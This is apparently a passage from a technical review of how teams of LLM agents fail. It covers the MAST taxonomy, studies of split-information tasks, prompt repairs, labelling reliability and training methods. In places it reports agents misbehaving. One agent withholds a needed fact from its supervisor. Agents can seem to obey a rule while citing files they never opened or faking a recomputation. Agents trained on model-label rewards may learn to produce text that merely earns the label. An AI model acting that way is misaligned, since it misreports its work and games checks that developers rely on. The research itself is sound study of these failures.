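Reading transcripts by hand soon becomes impractical, as Qi and colleagues point out, so researchers have tried to sort failures into types that a model can label. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and grouped the failures without a predefined list. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the transcripts, five at a time, and rewrote the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

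OpenAI's model o1 then applied the 14 types to 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agent teams.

| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside a role (1.5%) |
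| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe how the labelled failures divide, not how many runs had each one.

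Withholding information looks rare here, but one of the examples closely resembles the refund failure. An agent responsible for a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Ignoring a partner also looks rare, at 1.9%, whereas in *CooperBench* it accounted for 42% of the failed runs that Khatua and colleagues read.

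The difference probably comes from the kind of team. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that three of MAST's failure types (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) apply only to agents that share one process. These types make up a fifth of MAST's labels but don't arise when each agent has its own context, so a team like the refund pair would have a different mix of failures.

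The transcripts also come from old models. GPT-4o produced about 44% of them, and the rest come from GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models. Current models may well lose track of a conversation less often. The results also depended on the framework. With the same model and tasks, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many in the third. MAST is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting which failures will occur.

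Some failures also fit MAST's types badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to assign MAST types to three failures in teams that estimated probabilities. One, in which agents drifted toward the midpoint of their estimates, matched no type cleanly. The paper assigned it to type 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, but MAST defines type 2.4 as withholding information. The share of failures in each type can be compared across papers only if the papers define the types the same way.

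Cemri and colleagues also used the labels to repair ChatDev, which simulates a software company. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the last word raised success by 9.4%. ChatDev's reviews were also superficial, and a chess program had passed them without following the rules of chess. Adding a step that checked each program against the task's overall goal raised success by 15.6%. The test set has only 30 programs, so if these figures are percentage points, the repairs led to about three and five more successful programs, respectively.

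### Four steps that failed pairs skip

Sun and colleagues looked for failures specific to split information. They had a model describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, sorted the descriptions into 16 themes, and matched the themes to four steps of a conversation:

1. Every claim can be traced to something one of the agents has seen.
2. At least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact.
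3. Before the decisive claim, an agent states the facts from both sides together.
4. The agent that receives the answer works it out again before the conversation ends.

A model then judged which of the four steps each run contained. All four were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, and successful runs almost never contained an unsupported claim. Failed runs lacked 2.2 of the four steps on average. All four were missing from 22% of failed runs, but 13% contained all four, so missing steps don't explain every failure.

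A missing question was the omission most likely to occur alone, doing so in 14% of failed runs. A missing joint statement never occurred alone and usually accompanied a missing recomputation, since an agent can hardly rework a combination that nobody has written down.

In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the last step was missing. An agent wrote out a combined map that marked cell (3,4) as a wall. It then proposed a route through (3,4), said the cell was open, and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to notice the contradiction.

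To test whether the missing steps cause failures, Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to give a source for every quantity or mark it as assumed, and keep assumed values out of the final answer. Each agent had to ask for one specific fact in its second message. An agent had to list the facts from both sides and what followed from them before proposing an answer. Neither agent could end the conversation until the other had shown its recomputation, and replying "I agree" did not count.

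The researchers also removed each instruction in turn. The table gives the percentage of the collaboration gap that each version closed.

| Instructions | Spatial tasks | Relational tasks | Constraint tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27 | 41 | 53 | 38 |
| Without sources | 37 | −2 | 46 | 28 |
| Without the question | 12 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| Without the joint statement | 30 | 28 | 55 | 36 |
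| Without recomputation | 2 | 3 | 29 | 10 |

Recomputation mattered for every type of task. This simpler reading fits the table at least as well as Sun and colleagues' conclusion that each type depends on a different step: recomputation for spatial tasks, sources for relational ones and questions for constraints. On relational and constraint tasks, removing recomputation did almost as much harm as removing the instruction they consider decisive. The margins of error are also wide: the 41% on relational tasks could be anywhere from 3% to 79%. A developer with room for one instruction should probably start with recomputation.

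The size of the gain is unclear. It is 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the main results, but only 0.037 in a separate comparison over 31 tasks, where the score rose from 0.402 to 0.439. That comparison presumably used weaker models, because its starting score is well below the 0.62 that pairs averaged across all 11 models. Conversations dropped from 18.2 turns to 15.9 but contained 43% more text.

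### One transcript, before and after

The table applies the four steps to an invented run of the refund task, in the order in which the messages appeared.

| Missing step | What happened | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| A source for each claim | The orders agent wrote that totals are in dollars and that the refund function takes dollars too, although it had never seen the function. | "Totals are in dollars (`orders/models.py`, line 40). I assume the refund function takes dollars, but I haven't seen it." |
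| A question | The payments agent replied that the function was ready for the order total. The orders agent asked nothing. | The orders agent asks what to pass to refund exactly 40 dollars. The payments agent answers "4000" and cites `payments/refund.py`, lines 12–31. |
| A joint statement | The orders agent reported that the button now calls `refund(order.total)`. | "Totals are in dollars and the function takes cents, so the button has to multiply by 100." |
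| A recomputation | The payments agent wrote "Looks good" and ended the run. | "For a 40-dollar order, 40 × 100 = 4000. I ran the test and the customer got 40 dollars." |

The first wrong message is the orders agent's claim about a function it had never seen, so the developer could start by adding only the rule about sources and rerunning the team. If the orders agent marks its claim as an assumption but the payments agent doesn't react, the next repair is to require an answer to every stated assumption.

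Any of the four steps might have prevented the 40-cent refund, so it is hard to tell which rules a team needs. If two rules catch the same error, removing only one changes nothing, and both look useless. The developer should also try removing both at once before deleting them from the prompt.

### Errors that separate failed runs from successful ones

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a model used six broad categories to label 3,211 failed debates on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. The agents ran open models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents had an opportunity to correct an error but didn't. In 83.4%, they reached their decision in a flawed way, for example by agreeing before anyone had checked the answer.

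In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) also studied tasks in which information is split between agents. Pairs of GPT-4o agents described abstract shapes to each other, filled in a grid, compared two versions of a scene and gave directions on a map. They succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations. GPT-4o then extracted 1,621 failures from the transcripts, and software grouped them by similarity into six types. Coordination problems, such as declaring the task finished too soon, made up 52%, and failures to adapt made up 36%. The remaining 12% were mistakes in reading the screen or reasoning about space.

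The next table shows how often some of these errors occurred in successful and failed runs. It includes results from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST's labels to newer models.

| Error | Source | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking wrongly, Gemini 3 Flash | *Think Locally, Explain Globally* | 14% | 66% |
| Checking wrongly, GPT-OSS-120B | *Think Locally, Explain Globally* | 50% | 94% |
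| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | *Understanding Communication Failures* | 8% | 60% |
| Agreeing too early | *Understanding Communication Failures* | 20% | 71% |
| Faulty reasoning | *Understanding Communication Failures* | 35% | 35% |
| Not using feedback | Hernandez and Wilson | 22% | 79% |
| Not verifying progress | Hernandez and Wilson | 89% | 70% |

MAST, the four steps and the two later schemes divide failures differently, but they overlap in two places. All of them cover agents that accept a result without properly checking it. MAST and the two later schemes also cover agents that receive useful information and don't act on it. In one *PARLEY* conversation, an agent learned that two symbols in its answer were wrong, tried another answer, and then submitted the first one again. Sun and colleagues' four steps have no exact counterpart for this second failure, though a joint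 statement would at least force an agent to write the information down.

Hernandez and Wilson found more verification errors in successful runs than in failed ones. They suggest that successful agents were more active and so had more chances to make a recoverable mistake. A high count of these errors can therefore mean that agents check often.

The contrast between failed and successful debates is weaker than it looks. Failed debates end with an uncorrected error almost by definition, so it isn't surprising that 94.9% of them involved a failure to correct one. The instructions for labelling failed debates also presupposed a failure, while the model that labelled successful debates wasn't told the outcome.

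The study's own test of early warnings suggests that this matters. The researchers took 304 debates in pairs, with one debate in each pair ending in the right answer to a question and the other in a wrong answer to the same question. They had a model label three kinds of error in the debates without knowing the outcome. All three were nearly as common in the debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't. Agreeing too early, which had looked 3.5 times as common in failures, no longer distinguished the two groups.

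The researchers then trained a small statistical model to predict, after each round, whether one of these errors would begin in the next. It used only the agents' answers and stated confidence, not the text of their messages.

| Error | Share caught in advance | Share of warnings that were right | Accuracy if it never warned | Accuracy with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | 60% | 56% | 66% |
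| Leaving a disagreement unresolved | 70% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Not recovering after an agent gave no answer | 74% | 88% | 69% | 89% |

Only the last of these is impressive, and a simple rule that warned whenever an agent gave no answer came close. It caught 92% of the cases, and 74% of its warnings were right. The researchers suggest responding to each warning differently, for example by checking the evidence before agents agree, but they didn't test whether this improves the answers. A warning alone is a poor reason to reject an answer, because the errors were about equally common in debates that reached the right answer and those that didn't.

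The length of a conversation may be a more practical signal. In *PARLEY*, pairs still working at turn 12 eventually succeeded 37% of the time, and those still working at turn 20 succeeded 19% of the time. Harder puzzles also take longer, so these figures don't prove that starting again would help, but a developer can easily test whether it does.

Hernandez and Wilson also tested a repair by adding six instructions to the prompt, one for each type of failure. Agents had to treat their first interpretation as a hypothesis, make one change at a time, read all feedback, and switch strategy after two failures. In 200 new conversations, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. All four tasks improved, but no individual task's improvement was statistically significant.

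The new conversations used the same four tasks that had produced the list of failures, and one instruction mentioned the kind of feedback that the shape task gives, so nobody knows how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks. Hernandez and Wilson also added all six instructions at once and didn't compare them with a general request to work carefully, so the result doesn't show that the six types of failure were the right ones to target.

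### Checking a model's labels

All of these studies use models to label most of their transcripts. MAST's annotator was right 94% of the time, but this overstates its reliability because most failure types are absent from most runs. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. These figures imply that it raised a false alarm in about 3% of the cases where a failure was absent. If a failure occurs in only 2% of runs, an annotator with the same error rates would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the times it reported that failure. The share reported for a rare type, such as withholding information, may therefore consist largely of mistakes.

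Agreement was lower on Sun and colleagues' four steps. Four experts labelled 100 runs, and their kappa was only 0.40 on whether every claim had a source. Agreement between the model's labels and the experts' majority was 0.67 to 0.73 on the first three steps and 0.51 on recomputation, the step the prompt experiment suggests matters most. In *PARLEY*, GPT-4o labelled conversations between copies of itself, so it may have missed mistakes it tends to make.

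The labelling method also affects how reliable the labels are. In the study of debates, models that labelled whole transcripts directly gave unreliable results, especially for the finer types. The study's own procedure, which first extracted evidence from each debate and then mapped it to labels, agreed much better with human annotators.

A developer should hide the run's outcome from the labelling model and require it to quote the message behind each label, so that a script can confirm the quotation exists. The developer should also label perhaps 50 runs by hand, half of them successful, and compare those labels with the model's. The developer should ultimately judge a repair by a test such as the 40-dollar refund, because a prompt that requires sources can increase the number of cited claims without making the refund more likely to be right.

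### Changing the prompt or training the model

Repairing a failure by changing the prompt takes minutes, works with closed models and is easy to undo. But an agent can appear to follow an instruction without doing so, by citing a file it never opened or writing out a recomputation that just repeats the answer. It is usually safer to have software enforce the rule where it can, as it did for the group orders.

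Cemri and colleagues doubt that prompts and message formats are enough to fix failures between agents. They argue that models also need to get better at inferring what another agent needs to know, and they propose training them to do this, although they didn't try it.

In *MAPoRL* (2025), Park and colleagues trained several models together with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. They rewarded correct answers and messages that helped correct a partner. The models collaborated effectively when trained together but not when trained separately, and the benefit carried over to subjects outside the training data.

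In *SWEET-RL* (2025), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to work with a simulated human partner on programming and web design. To find which messages to change, they had a second model, which could see the reference solution, score each of the agent's turns during training, so the agent didn't have to learn from the final result alone. This raised success by 6 percentage points over other ways of training on long conversations. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that debate slightly outperformed a majority vote when they combined their confidence training with more varied starting answers.

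These gains are no larger than those from the prompt experiments, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Training also needs many runs with a reliable score, and agents that have trained only with each other may develop habits that a new partner doesn't share. If the reward comes from a model's labels, agents may learn to produce text that gets the label.

General improvements in models have probably helped more than either approach so far. On the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, the strongest models lost far less by working in pairs than the weakest ones. Cemri and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that better models alone would not remove every failure on their list. That still seems right, since even groups built on Claude Mythos 5 sometimes chose the wrong option in Anthropic's hidden-profile tests. But better models have closed more of the gap than the paper's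 emphasis on system design would suggest.

For most developers, it is practical to try the current model first, then add a rule to the prompt or software, and consider training only if the same failure persists across hundreds of similar tasks. The refund team would need thousands of comparable jobs to justify training, whereas a required source, a question about the unit and the 40-dollar test add only a few lines to its instructions.
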